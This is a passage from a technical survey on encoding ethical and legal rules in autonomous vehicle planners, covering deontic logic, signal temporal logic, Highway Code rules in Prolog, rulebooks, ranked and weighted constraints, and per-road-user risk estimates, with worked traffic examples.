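| Ego vehicle goes | 0 (collision) | 5 |

Waiting is better in both columns, so it is the only optimal choice and the ego vehicle ought to yield. If the vehicle goes anyway, "the ego vehicle yields" is false, but the obligation to yield still holds.

Suppose the designer changes the 5 to a 9 because a driver who brakes is probably happy to let the ego vehicle in. Waiting is still better if the other car keeps its speed, but going is better if it brakes. Neither choice dominates, so both are optimal. Since going does not guarantee yielding, the ego vehicle no longer has an obligation to yield and has permission to go. How often other drivers brake makes no difference. Even if 99 in 100 keep their speed, the ego vehicle may go, and it will collide with those who do. The joint autonomy test ignored probability in a similar way.

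As the example shows, this version of deontic logic derives obligations from a ranking of outcomes, as a consequentialist would. Despite its name, deontic logic is not tied to deontological ethics. This version can also produce obligations that nobody intended. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that if every optimal history happens to keep the motor's energy use within some limit, the car is obligated to stay within that limit.

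### Duties after a breach

In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a car behind a slower one can stay in its lane or pass using the opposite lane. Passing risks a head-on collision, so every history in which the car stays has a higher value, and the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it reaches a new moment with new choices. Staying in the opposite lane would then lead to a collision, so the car ought to return to its own lane, which it can do within two time steps. The duty to return follows from the values of the histories, whereas a designer using only temporal logic would have to add a separate rule for cars that have wrongly pulled out.

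A duty does not always persist after it is breached, however. *Algorithmic Ethics*, a 2021 article by the same two researchers, gives an abstract counterexample that we can translate into traffic. Suppose a car ought to stop before a crossing but accelerates instead. It could still stop in time, but only by braking so hard that the car behind might hit it. If the best remaining histories are those in which the car drives through, it no longer has a duty to stop. A car could therefore escape a duty by first making it dangerous to fulfil. The article proves that a duty to eventually bring something about persists if the car has acted optimally and has not yet been able to fulfil it.

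### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a set of obligations

The 2020 paper tests the logic on RSS. It adds a sixth rule to the original five, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap, drawn from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' remarks on lane changes. It leaves out two of the five, on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes where possible, as too vague to formalise.

The simplest version of the first rule is that a car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car in front. If a crash has become unavoidable, no choice can guarantee this. The 2020 paper treats this as an impossible duty, but *Algorithmic Ethics* explains that the duty lapses, because the optimal choices no longer guarantee what it requires. Both works also offer a weaker version, that a car ought to refrain from *deliberately* ensuring a crash, where "deliberately" means that a crash was not already inevitable.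 The weaker version is easier to apply over a long drive, since no single action can guarantee that no crash will ever happen. But it allows an action that makes a crash very likely without making it certain, so another part of the software has to prevent that crash.

The third rule, that right of way is given and not taken, was harder to formalize. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote it as a duty to ensure that "either I do not proceed, or everyone else gives way to me". If the car is skidding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the first option is impossible. If the duty still holds, the car ought to make everyone else give way. They consider this unreasonable because the car cannot control the others.

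Under Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's revised rule, no car proceeds unless it has been granted right of way, and the cars as a group must grant it to one of them. But "I do not proceed unless granted right of way" is logically equivalent to "either I do not proceed, or I have been granted right of way", so a skidding car would still have a duty to obtain right of way. The group duty does not determine which car goes first, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave open what it requires of each car.

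The 2020 paper formalises the sixth rule as a *duty* not to insist on waiting for right of way when changing lanes, and notes that RSS therefore sometimes requires a car to force its way in. *Algorithmic Ethics* replaces the duty with a *permission*, so the car may drive assertively or wait. The rule's original wording fits either reading, and a developer who programs a car without formalising the rule might choose one without noticing.

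The most serious criticism concerns crashes between other road users. RSS holds a car responsible only for crashes it is involved in. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the car behind it brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the first car "not to refrain" from facilitating this crash. In their logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows cars to facilitate crashes between others.

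The equivalence is valid, but the formula describes a car that *ensures* a crash whatever the others do. Repeated braking only makes a crash more likely, and the third driver could have prevented it by keeping a safe distance. The proof therefore shows a gap in RSS for crashes that a car can guarantee. To cover ordinary bad driving, the logic would need to express that a car contributed to a crash or raised its probability.

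### Checking which obligations a controller has

A designer who wants a car to have certain obligations also needs to check that the values produce them. *Algorithmic Ethics* does this by model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a finite model. The model is a set of states, such as "on the highway", connected by actions with numerical weights. A formula combines the weights along a run into the value of that run, for example by taking the shortest time to collision that occurs in it. The check has three steps:

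1. For each action available now, find the best and worst values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst value.
3. For each remaining action, check whether every run that begins with it satisfies the required condition.

The controller has the obligation if all the remaining actions pass. In the junction example, waiting gives values from 6 to 8 and going gives values from 0 to 5, so the program discards going and the controller has an obligation to yield. When the highest value for going changes from 5 to 9, the ranges overlap and both actions remain.

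A positive result shows that the controller has an obligation, which it may still violate. The computation grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the condition. The article gives this theoretical bound but no measured run times.

As a case study, the article models a controller published in 2004 that takes a car onto an automated highway, along it and off again. In the first model, a collision is possible from almost every state, because another car without the controller could drive recklessly. The program found that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, or even to avoid one at the next step, except after it had given up trying to enter. This follows from the definition of obligation, under which a car has a duty only to bring about what it can guarantee alone. The article describes avoiding collisions as a task for the whole group, but its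 analysis also leaves out any duty to make collisions less likely.

The second model includes another car implicitly, through its possible actions. A collision now happens only if the ego vehicle does not yield and the other car drives aggressively. With a high weight on yielding, the ego vehicle has an obligation not to collide at the next step. When the weights also make not yielding optimal, that obligation no longer holds and the ego vehicle is permitted to drive aggressively.

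The weights can also cause conflicts between reasonable aims. In the article's example, the vehicle is an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. It has permission to do so in the first model, but in the second, weights that favour courteous cruising can remove this permission. Model checking can reveal such effects before anyone builds the car, though this study used only a small state diagram and no real vehicle.

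### A yielding rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities over time. It has no operator for obligation, but it can show whether a particular trajectory satisfied a rule and by how much. Take an illustrative rule that, for four seconds, the car must stay at least 2 metres from a crossing whenever a pedestrian is on it:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\big(p>0\;\Rightarrow\; g\ge 2\big)$$

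$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}$ means "at every time from 0 to 4 seconds". The rule uses two signals, $p$ and $g$, both measured in metres. $p$ is how far the pedestrian has walked into the road, and is negative while she is on the pavement. $g$ is the gap between the car and the crossing, and is zero while the car is on it.

The robustness score replaces "true" and "false" with margins. The condition $g\ge 2$ has the score $g-2$, and $p>0$ has the score $p$. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger score, and "always" takes the smallest score over the period. Since "if $p>0$ then $g\ge 2$" means "$p$ is not above 0, or $g\ge 2$", the score for the whole rule is

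$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 4}\;\max\big(-p(t),\; g(t)-2\big)$$

Suppose the pedestrian starts 1 metre from the kerb and walks at 1.5 m/s across a road 7 metres wide. The car is travelling at 8 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The table compares a car that starts braking 19 metres from the crossing with one that starts braking at 17.5 metres.

| Time (s) | $p$ (m) | Gap, braking from 19 m | Score | Gap, braking from 17.5 m | Score |
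|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 19 | 17 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first car satisfies the rule with a score of 1 because it had a metre to spare. The second breaks it with a score of −0.5 because it stopped half a metre too close. A planner can require a score of at least zero as a hard constraint or include the score in its cost function. Manas and colleagues consider such scores useful for laws that require, for example, a "sufficient" distance.

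The score measures how small a change in the signals would have satisfied the formula, not how serious the breach was. Suppose the pedestrian steps into the road, sees that a car isn't going to stop, and freezes 10 centimetres from the kerb while it drives over the crossing at 50 km/h. The car's gap falls to zero, but $-p$ never falls below −0.1, so the score is −0.1. This car scores better than the one that stopped half a metre too close, because the formula would have been satisfied if the pedestrian had stood just 10 centimetres further back.

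Units cause a similar difficulty. If the rule also limited speed, a car 1 metre too close and a car 1 m/s too fast would both score −1 unless the designer scaled one measure against the other.

### Traffic law as formal rules

Manas and colleagues survey temporal-logic versions of traffic law, including German highway rules, such as passing only on the left, and rules on right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) add operators for "in front", "behind", "left" and "right" on a grid, which makes rules about neighbouring vehicles easier to write. Their logic has no operator for obligation. They checked modelled scenarios such as following, overtaking and driving in a platoon.

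In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. Some original rules needed several Prolog rules, and others did not apply, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. Each Prolog rule lists the car's beliefs and intentions that make the rule apply, and the actions that follow. It labels each action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. For instance, if the car believes visibility is seriously reduced, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

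Vague duties become undefined labels when they are translated into logic. When a simulated car left its fog lights on after leaving a foggy area, the program returned four instructions: turn off the fog lights, be considerate to others, drive with care and attention, and do not drive dangerously. Only the first is specific enough for a computer to carry out. Collenette and colleagues say that consideration is very difficult to define and measure, and they do not attempt to do so.

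Collenette and colleagues tested two kinds of car in a simulated grid world. One followed all the instructions, while the other, called "morally bankrupt", followed only those labelled "must". Both obeyed traffic lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They conclude that specific recommendations can partly substitute for vague duties such as consideration. The experiment also shows that a car can break a legal duty without detecting the breach. The second car was required to "be considerate", but the program did not test whether a right turn was considerate.

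Most of the Code's rules do not apply in emergencies, so each Prolog rule has the label "standard" or "emergency". The car itself reports whether it is in an emergency, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the report is accurate. A car that wrongly reported an emergency would be exempt from most of the Code.

Rules can also conflict. In the Highway Code, a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. The program does not represent this order; it returns every applicable instruction and leaves the car to choose between them. Collenette and colleagues also describe a different approach, which expresses Queensland's overtaking rules in a deontic logic where exceptions can override general rules. Its developers tested it on simulated overtaking and asked experts to interpret the results.

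### Proving that a machine chooses the most ethical plan

Collenette and colleagues argue that a car may set aside nearly all the Highway Code's rules if ethically necessary. They cite *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis et al., 2016), in which an unmanned aircraft may ignore the Rules of the Air if doing so will save lives. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), the system in the 2016 paper ranks its available plans by ethical principles, and formal verification can prove that it selects the most ethical one under a stated policy.

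This guarantee covers only the choice among the plans the planner proposes. If the planner never proposes a safe emergency landing, the system can provably choose the best available plan and still choose a bad one. The proof also depends on correct information about each plan. Drechsler and Plump make this point about their system, which compares actions by the ethical properties they violate. If the software wrongly classifies an action as harmless, a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate. Collenette and colleagues report that later work adapted the 2016 system to automated vehicles, but that its implementation did not explicitly include legal rules.

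More recent studies combine deontic and temporal operators, so a specification can require a system to fulfil a duty at all times or by a deadline. Drechsler and Plump describe one by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem proving to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Neither system involves motion, so the study provides no evidence about motion planning. In work closer to autonomous driving, Ghosh and Smith classified actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and used model checking on a case study of an unmanned aircraft.

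### Enforcing ethical rules at run time

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that enforces rules while a machine operates. The rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, and each has a default followed by exceptions. A driving rule in this format could be:

- If a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing, stop,
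- unless she waves the car on, in which case proceed,
- unless someone else is already crossing, in which case stay stopped.

When several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. If someone waves the car on while another person is crossing, the car stays stopped. If the two exceptions were in the opposite order, the car would drive at the person on the crossing. The format handles exceptions clearly, but only if the author thinks of them and puts them in the right order.

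De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a care robot that supervises exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre, and revised them after interviews with four academic experts. One component monitors the robot's situation, a second works out which obligations apply, and a third turns those obligations into tasks. In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the software always produced the expected obligation. The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they checked whether the program applies the rules correctly but not whether a robot would recognise when someone is in pain.

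The timing tests used a small wheeled robot connected to a workstation that ran the enforcement software. Responses took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and 99 per cent took 93 milliseconds or less. De Sanctis and colleagues reasonably call this delay negligible for a care robot, but it would use up most of the tenth of a second that a car's planner has to produce each new trajectory. Much of the delay came from communication between programs and from the software around the rules. Evaluating the nine rules took 1.7 milliseconds on average, and evaluating an artificial set about as large as an existing rule set for an automated car took 15 milliseconds. The researchers also demonstrated one of the exercise rules on a humanoid robot but did not test the system on a road vehicle.

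## Hard constraints, costs and ranked rules inside the planner

Designers can also put ethical rules directly into the planner's optimisation problem, so no separate program has to enforce them. In 2015, Gerdes and Thornton proposed writing deontological rules as constraints and consequentialist aims as terms in the cost function.

Gerdes and Thornton treated avoiding collisions as a constraint. Giving a collision a cost a million times larger than that of a change in steering angle would have a similar effect, but costs of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. They suggested treating traffic laws as costs, because human drivers already weigh these laws against other aims. For example, drivers roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to get past a double-parked car.

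The division between constraints and costs depends on the form of a rule, which may not match the moral reason for it. "Total expected injuries must stay below a set figure" is a constraint, though the thinking behind it is consequentialist. A duty to be considerate has no obvious cut-off, so a designer might express it as a cost.

Many planners combine constraints and costs through model predictive control. The controller optimises a trajectory for the next few seconds, carries out only the first step, then measures the scene again and repeats the optimisation. Gerdes and Thornton simulated such a controller on a two-lane road with an obstacle in the car's lane. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, which made the obstruction longer for everyone behind it. When crossing a boundary added a cost instead, the car could drive round the obstacle.

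### When no trajectory meets every constraint

Suppose the designer adds another hard constraint, that the car must not block the road for more than a minute. If the obstacle stays longer than that, no trajectory satisfies every constraint, and the solver returns no plan at all. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a slack variable $s_k$, which measures how far the car breaks a constraint at step $k$:

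$$\min \sum_k \big(\ell(x_k,u_k)+w\,s_k\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x_k)\le s_k,\quad s_k\ge 0$$

The weight $w$ is the penalty for each unit of violation. If $w$ is large enough, the planner keeps the slack at zero when possible and otherwise looks for a small violation. Gerdes and Thornton enforced their ranking of collisions by giving more important constraints larger weights. They describe the result as a hybrid, in which the car follows rules until it can't and then weighs costs.

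### A truck beside a solid line

The choice of weights can decide what the ego vehicle does even in a minor conflict. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in its lane, which is 4 metres wide and has a solid line on the far side. The truck leaves 2.2 metres free. The ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and should pass at least 1 metre from the truck, because the truck's driver may step out. There is no oncoming traffic, and the truck will leave in two minutes.

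| Movement | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 120 s |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 m | 2 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 | 6 s |

A summed cost needs a common unit. If each second of delay costs one point, the planner's choice depends on how many points the designer charges for each metre of the two distances:

| Points per metre of clearance shortfall | Points per metre over the line | Wait | Cross | Squeeze | Choice |
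|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 120 | 32 | 66 | Cross |
| 100 | 150 | 120 | 92 | 66 | Squeeze |
| 300 | 250 | 120 | 152 | 186 | Wait |

None of these weights is obviously wrong, but a designer who tuned them on other roads might not foresee that, with those in the middle row, the car passes just 40 centimetres from the truck. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also argue that weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret.

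The shape of the penalty also affects the car's path. Many cost functions square each error, which gives two small breaches a lower total penalty than one large one. With a penalty of 100 points per square metre for both distances, the car would cross the line by about 30 centimetres and pass about 70 centimetres from the truck, breaking both rules.

Ranked rules need no weights. The planner compares movements on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

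| Order of priority | Choice |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, delay | Wait |
| Line, clearance, delay | Wait |
| Clearance, delay, line | Cross |
| Delay first, then either order | Cross |
| Line, delay, clearance | Squeeze |

Under a summed cost, the car's choice also depends on the length of the delay. With 300 and 250 points per metre, the car waits if the truck will stay for two minutes but crosses if it will stay for more than 152 seconds. Under the order "clearance, line, delay", the car waits however long the truck stays.

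### How a rulebook compares trajectories

A designer may not want to rank every pair of rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced rulebooks, a format that lets designers leave some pairs unranked, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. Each rule can use its own measure, such as seconds for delay and kinetic energy for a collision.

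The priority order may be partial. In Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are not comparable. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ when

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

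In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on something more important.

Suppose clearance ranks above both not crossing the line and avoiding delay, but those two aren't ranked against each other. Crossing and waiting both beat squeezing past because they leave more clearance, even though each does worse on a lower-ranked rule. The ranking leaves the choice between crossing and waiting open, since they tie on clearance and each does better on one of the other two rules. The car must still do one or the other, so the designer needs another way to choose.

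In a February 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed algorithms for planning with rulebooks. Iowa State University, where two of them work, presents rulebooks in its announcement as an alternative to a single cost function that blends safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. Clarence Oxford (2026), in *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*, reports that the algorithms outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods broke down, but gives no figures.

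Oxford also writes that a system of hard and soft constraints cannot choose between two options that both break the top constraint. That is true of strict constraints, but a planner with slack variables can still choose by comparing penalties. The advantage of a rulebook is that a court or regulator can trace the choice to a stated priority, which is hard to do with a table of weights.

Wongpiromsarn explains that the algorithms need scores for which the violation over a whole journey is the sum of the violations over its parts. The planner can then build a good plan from good sections. Delay can be summed this way, but an STL robustness score can't, because it depends only on the worst moment.

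### Calculating with a ranking

Halder and colleagues built a planner for ranked STL rules, to take over when the ordinary planner finds no trajectory that keeps them all. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. They divide each violation score into a few levels, which lets them pack the whole ranking into one number:

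$$\text{total}=32\times\text{collision}+4\times\text{progress}+\text{lane}$$

The lane level runs from 0 to 3 and the progress level from 0 to 6, so the lower two rules together add at most 27 points, less than a single collision adds.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes and fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
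| Gets furthest and fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking exactly if each score has a limited number of levels, but no finite weight guarantees the ranking when a score is a distance that can take any value. Even at 10,000 points per metre, crossing the solid line by 1 centimetre adds a penalty of only 100 points, so the ego vehicle behind the truck would cross to save two minutes.

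To find a low total, the planner tries up to 1,000 random sequences of steering and acceleration, scores the resulting trajectories, and then samples more narrowly around the better ones. It repeats this 20 times. Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark collection, and it took 0.38 seconds on average.

They compared it with the usual method, which optimises the top rule, fixes that score and moves on to the next rule. The usual method found no feasible solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, because few random samples matched all the fixed scores. When it succeeded, its trajectories were about as good but took 4.9 seconds to find. The new planner took 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor, which is still almost four times the tenth of a second available in a car. Sampling can also miss the best trajectory,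 and the research planner FrenetiX found a better one in about a quarter of the scenarios.

The tests also show how much the car's behavior depends on the details of the ranking. In the list of 12 rules, staying in the lane ranked above keeping to the schedule, whereas in the broken-down-vehicle example, progress ranked above staying in the lane. A car with the longer list would therefore tend to wait where the car in the example overtakes. The planner also scored collisions only by whether they happened, although Halder and colleagues say other scales are possible. If every available trajectory ends in a collision, they all tie on that rule regardless of impact speed, and a lower-ranked rule such as staying in the lane may decide which collision occurs.

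### Ranking rules when the outcome is uncertain

A planner has to choose before it knows what others will do, and their behaviour may depend on its choice. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will step into the road whatever the car does. Some pedestrians will also cross if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way.

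| Car's movement | Chance of collision | Squared impact speed | Average collision score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 | Stops traffic, jolts passengers |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | Leaves its lane |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. On average it has the worst collision score of the four.

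Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$, such as the average or the worst case, and a tolerated level $\gamma$. The score that enters the ranking is the excess over that level:

$$r_{\text{risk}}=\max\{\rho-\gamma,\;0\}$$

Avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the car keeps going, because doing so breaks no other rule. If the designer tolerates less, the car brakes to a stop, or moves over if the designer allows a one-metre departure from the lane rule. If collision risk is measured by the worst case and the tolerated level is between 175 and 225, slowing gently is best.

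Strict rankings are hard to use in traffic without some tolerated level of risk. Otherwise, the car would stop for every group of people on a pavement, since any reduction in collision risk would outweigh any amount of delay.

### Exceptional driving and legal duties

Wongpiromsarn's numbers do not show why one rule should rank above another. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, take the order from American law. They treat the traffic code, court decisions and the general duty of care as a social contract for driving. On this view, a car meets its ethical obligations by meeting its legal duties to each road user, and has no duty to produce the best overall result.

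They call driving exceptional when duties conflict with the traffic code or with one another. The necessity defence already covers some of these cases. It can excuse someone who broke a rule to prevent greater harm. In a case about reckless driving to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". For this defence, Florida's jury instructions require, among other things, a real and imminent danger of significant harm, no other reasonable way to avoid it, and less harm caused than avoided.

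D'Amato and colleagues turn this into a sequence for a planner that predicts a collision. A pedestrian, for example, has stepped in front of the car:

1. Look for a trajectory that avoids the collision, keeps the required distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, give up the required distance from the pedestrian, but not from anyone else.
3. If that is not enough, break the traffic code as well, provided that the car can return to legal driving or reach a safe state by the end of the trajectory.
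4. If the collision is still unavoidable, brake and steer to reduce it, while keeping the required distance from everyone else.

On a two-lane road with a double yellow line, the car therefore swerves across the line if the opposite lane is empty. If there is oncoming traffic, it brakes as hard as possible in its own lane, even if it will hit the pedestrian. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real case in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

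D'Amato and colleagues defend this rule with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to produce a better overall outcome. The oncoming driver has done nothing to create the danger, and the car may not use that driver to solve someone else's problem. Under the rule, programmers also do not have to predict injuries several seconds ahead, which they cannot do reliably.

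The argument is less convincing when the swerve would not cause a crash. Suppose the duty of care requires 1 metre between passing cars, and swerving would save the pedestrian but leave only 80 centimetres. The swerve would breach the car's duty to the oncoming driver, so the principles forbid it and the pedestrian is hit. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that an overly cautious distance could rule out useful evasive action, and want it shorter than the following distance in RSS. A shorter distance makes the problem rarer, but it can arise with any margin greater than zero.

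The truck beside the solid line is an easier case under these principles. Two minutes of delay is not an imminent harm, so the necessity defence does not apply. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the designer may count the truck as one and let the car cross when it is reasonably safe. If the code forbids all crossing, the car waits. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators. Gerdes and Thornton's earlier proposal would have weighed obeying the line against mobility.

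This approach gives designers a public source for their priorities, but each American state has its own code, and few traffic cases reach the appeal courts that clarify it. A judge or jury also decides on necessity after the event, for one driver in one emergency, whereas a designer must decide in advance for every car that runs the software.

### Maximising value subject to a moral principle

Kim and colleagues' utility principle picks the action that does the most good among those that the other principles permit. A designer can apply the same idea to a policy, which states what the car will do in every situation it may meet. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$, and $M(\pi)$ states that the policy satisfies a moral principle, the problem is

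$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\pi)$$

Suppose one truck in five stops just before a bend that hides oncoming traffic. A policy of always crossing the line costs 2 seconds per truck. A designer who considers this reckless adds the principle that the car must never enter the opposite lane blind, expecting the car to wait for the trucks near bends. That would bring the average delay to

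$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 120=25.6\text{ seconds}$$

But if the value function counts only delay, the best permitted policy is to squeeze past those trucks, with an average delay of 2.8 seconds. The planner maximises value within what the principle allows, and this principle does not require clearance. Once the designer adds the 1-metre clearance to the principle, the car waits near bends, and the two requirements together add 23.6 seconds per truck compared with always crossing. The method makes this extra delay explicit, so people can debate whether the safety is worth it.

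A principle can also refer to probability. Wongpiromsarn describes planning that caps the chance of an unsafe outcome as a two-level rulebook that ranks the cap above performance.

### Who may set the order

Oxford reports a proposal under which regulators would set the top rules, such as not harming people or property, and manufacturers could add their own below them. In the truck example, the rule against crossing the solid line would belong to the legal layer and the rule against delay to the manufacturer's, so every company's car would wait.

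However, the order of the rules does not fully determine which movement the planner chooses. In Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example, each of the four movements is best under some combination of risk measure and tolerated risk level, even though the order stays the same. A regulator who fixed the order but let manufacturers choose those two settings would leave them most of the decision. Asking the public may not produce a single answer either, since people disagreed about the best way to drive in preference research that Wongpiromsarn cites.

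Because their planner breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve each rule-breaking manoeuvre during the drive. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. A human operator could reasonably approve a pass around a parked truck, but there would be no time to ask one when a pedestrian is in the road.

### Small breaches of important rules

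A strict ranking lets a trivial breach of a high rule outweigh a grave breach of a lower one. Even if the ego vehicle had to cross the line by only 1 centimetre to pass the truck with full clearance, the order "clearance, line, delay" would make it wait for hours. In a numerical example from Halder and colleagues, violation scores of 3.005 and 100 are preferred to scores of 3.006 and 2 because the first score decides.

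They address this by dividing violations into levels, so that nearly equal violations count as equal. However, the lowest level contains only perfect compliance, so crossing the line by 1 centimetre still counts as worse than not crossing it. Levels help when every available trajectory breaks the rule. To let the car pass the truck, the designer needs a tolerance like Wongpiromsarn's, under which the first few centimetres score zero.

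Ignoring any difference of less than, say, 10 centimetres can make the ranking circular. Suppose three trajectories cross the line by 0, 8 and 16 centimetres, with delays of 30, 20 and 10 seconds. The 8-centimetre trajectory ranks above the one that stays in the lane, because the difference is negligible and it is faster. The 16-centimetre trajectory ranks above the 8-centimetre one for the same reason. But the trajectory that stays in the lane ranks above the 16-centimetre one, because that difference is large enough to count. Fixed levels avoid the circle, but they treat 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres differently if a boundary falls between them.

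Designers can also split each rule by severity and interleave the parts. For example, the planner could, in order of priority, avoid crossing the line by more than a metre, delays of more than ten minutes, smaller crossings, and shorter delays. The ego vehicle would then wait two minutes for the truck, but would cross the line by 60 centimetres if the truck's driver had gone for the afternoon. Under D'Amato and colleagues' principles, a manufacturer could adopt that order only where the traffic code already allows drivers to go round an obstruction.

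## Limits on the risk imposed on each road user

Almost any manoeuvre on a public road could injure someone, so a rule against every manoeuvre that might cause harm would forbid nearly everything. A rule that permits any manoeuvre that might turn out well would allow too much, as the autonomy test does in the braking case. To distinguish reckless overtaking from careful overtaking, a planner has to estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

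*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk to each road user separately for every candidate trajectory. A designer can therefore limit the risk to each person as well as the total risk.

### Collision probability times harm

The risk to a road user is $R=p\,H$, where $p$ is the probability of a collision with the ego vehicle and $H$ is the harm that person would suffer, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst harm.

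A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and, around it, a bell curve of other positions they might occupy. The planner uses this curve and the shapes of the autonomous vehicle and the other road user to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment of its trajectory.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If road users $A$ and $B$ travel at speeds $v_A$ and $v_B$, with an angle $\alpha$ between their directions, the speed of one relative to the other is

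$$v_{\text{rel}}=\sqrt{v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2}$$

The lighter road user undergoes more of this change. With masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, the change for $A$ is

$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. An S-shaped curve then converts the change into harm:

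$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ estimates the probability of at least one injury rated 3 or higher on a medical scale from 0 to 6, so $R$ is roughly the chance of a serious injury. The researchers leave out age, gender and damage to property, and decline to rank death against lifelong disability.

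A trajectory's risk value for each person is the highest value of $p\,H$ at any moment. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the maximum because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent. As a result, driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds can have the same risk value as doing so for one second.

### How the planner chooses a trajectory

The planner repeats four steps:

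1. Generate many possible trajectories and calculate every road user's risk on each.
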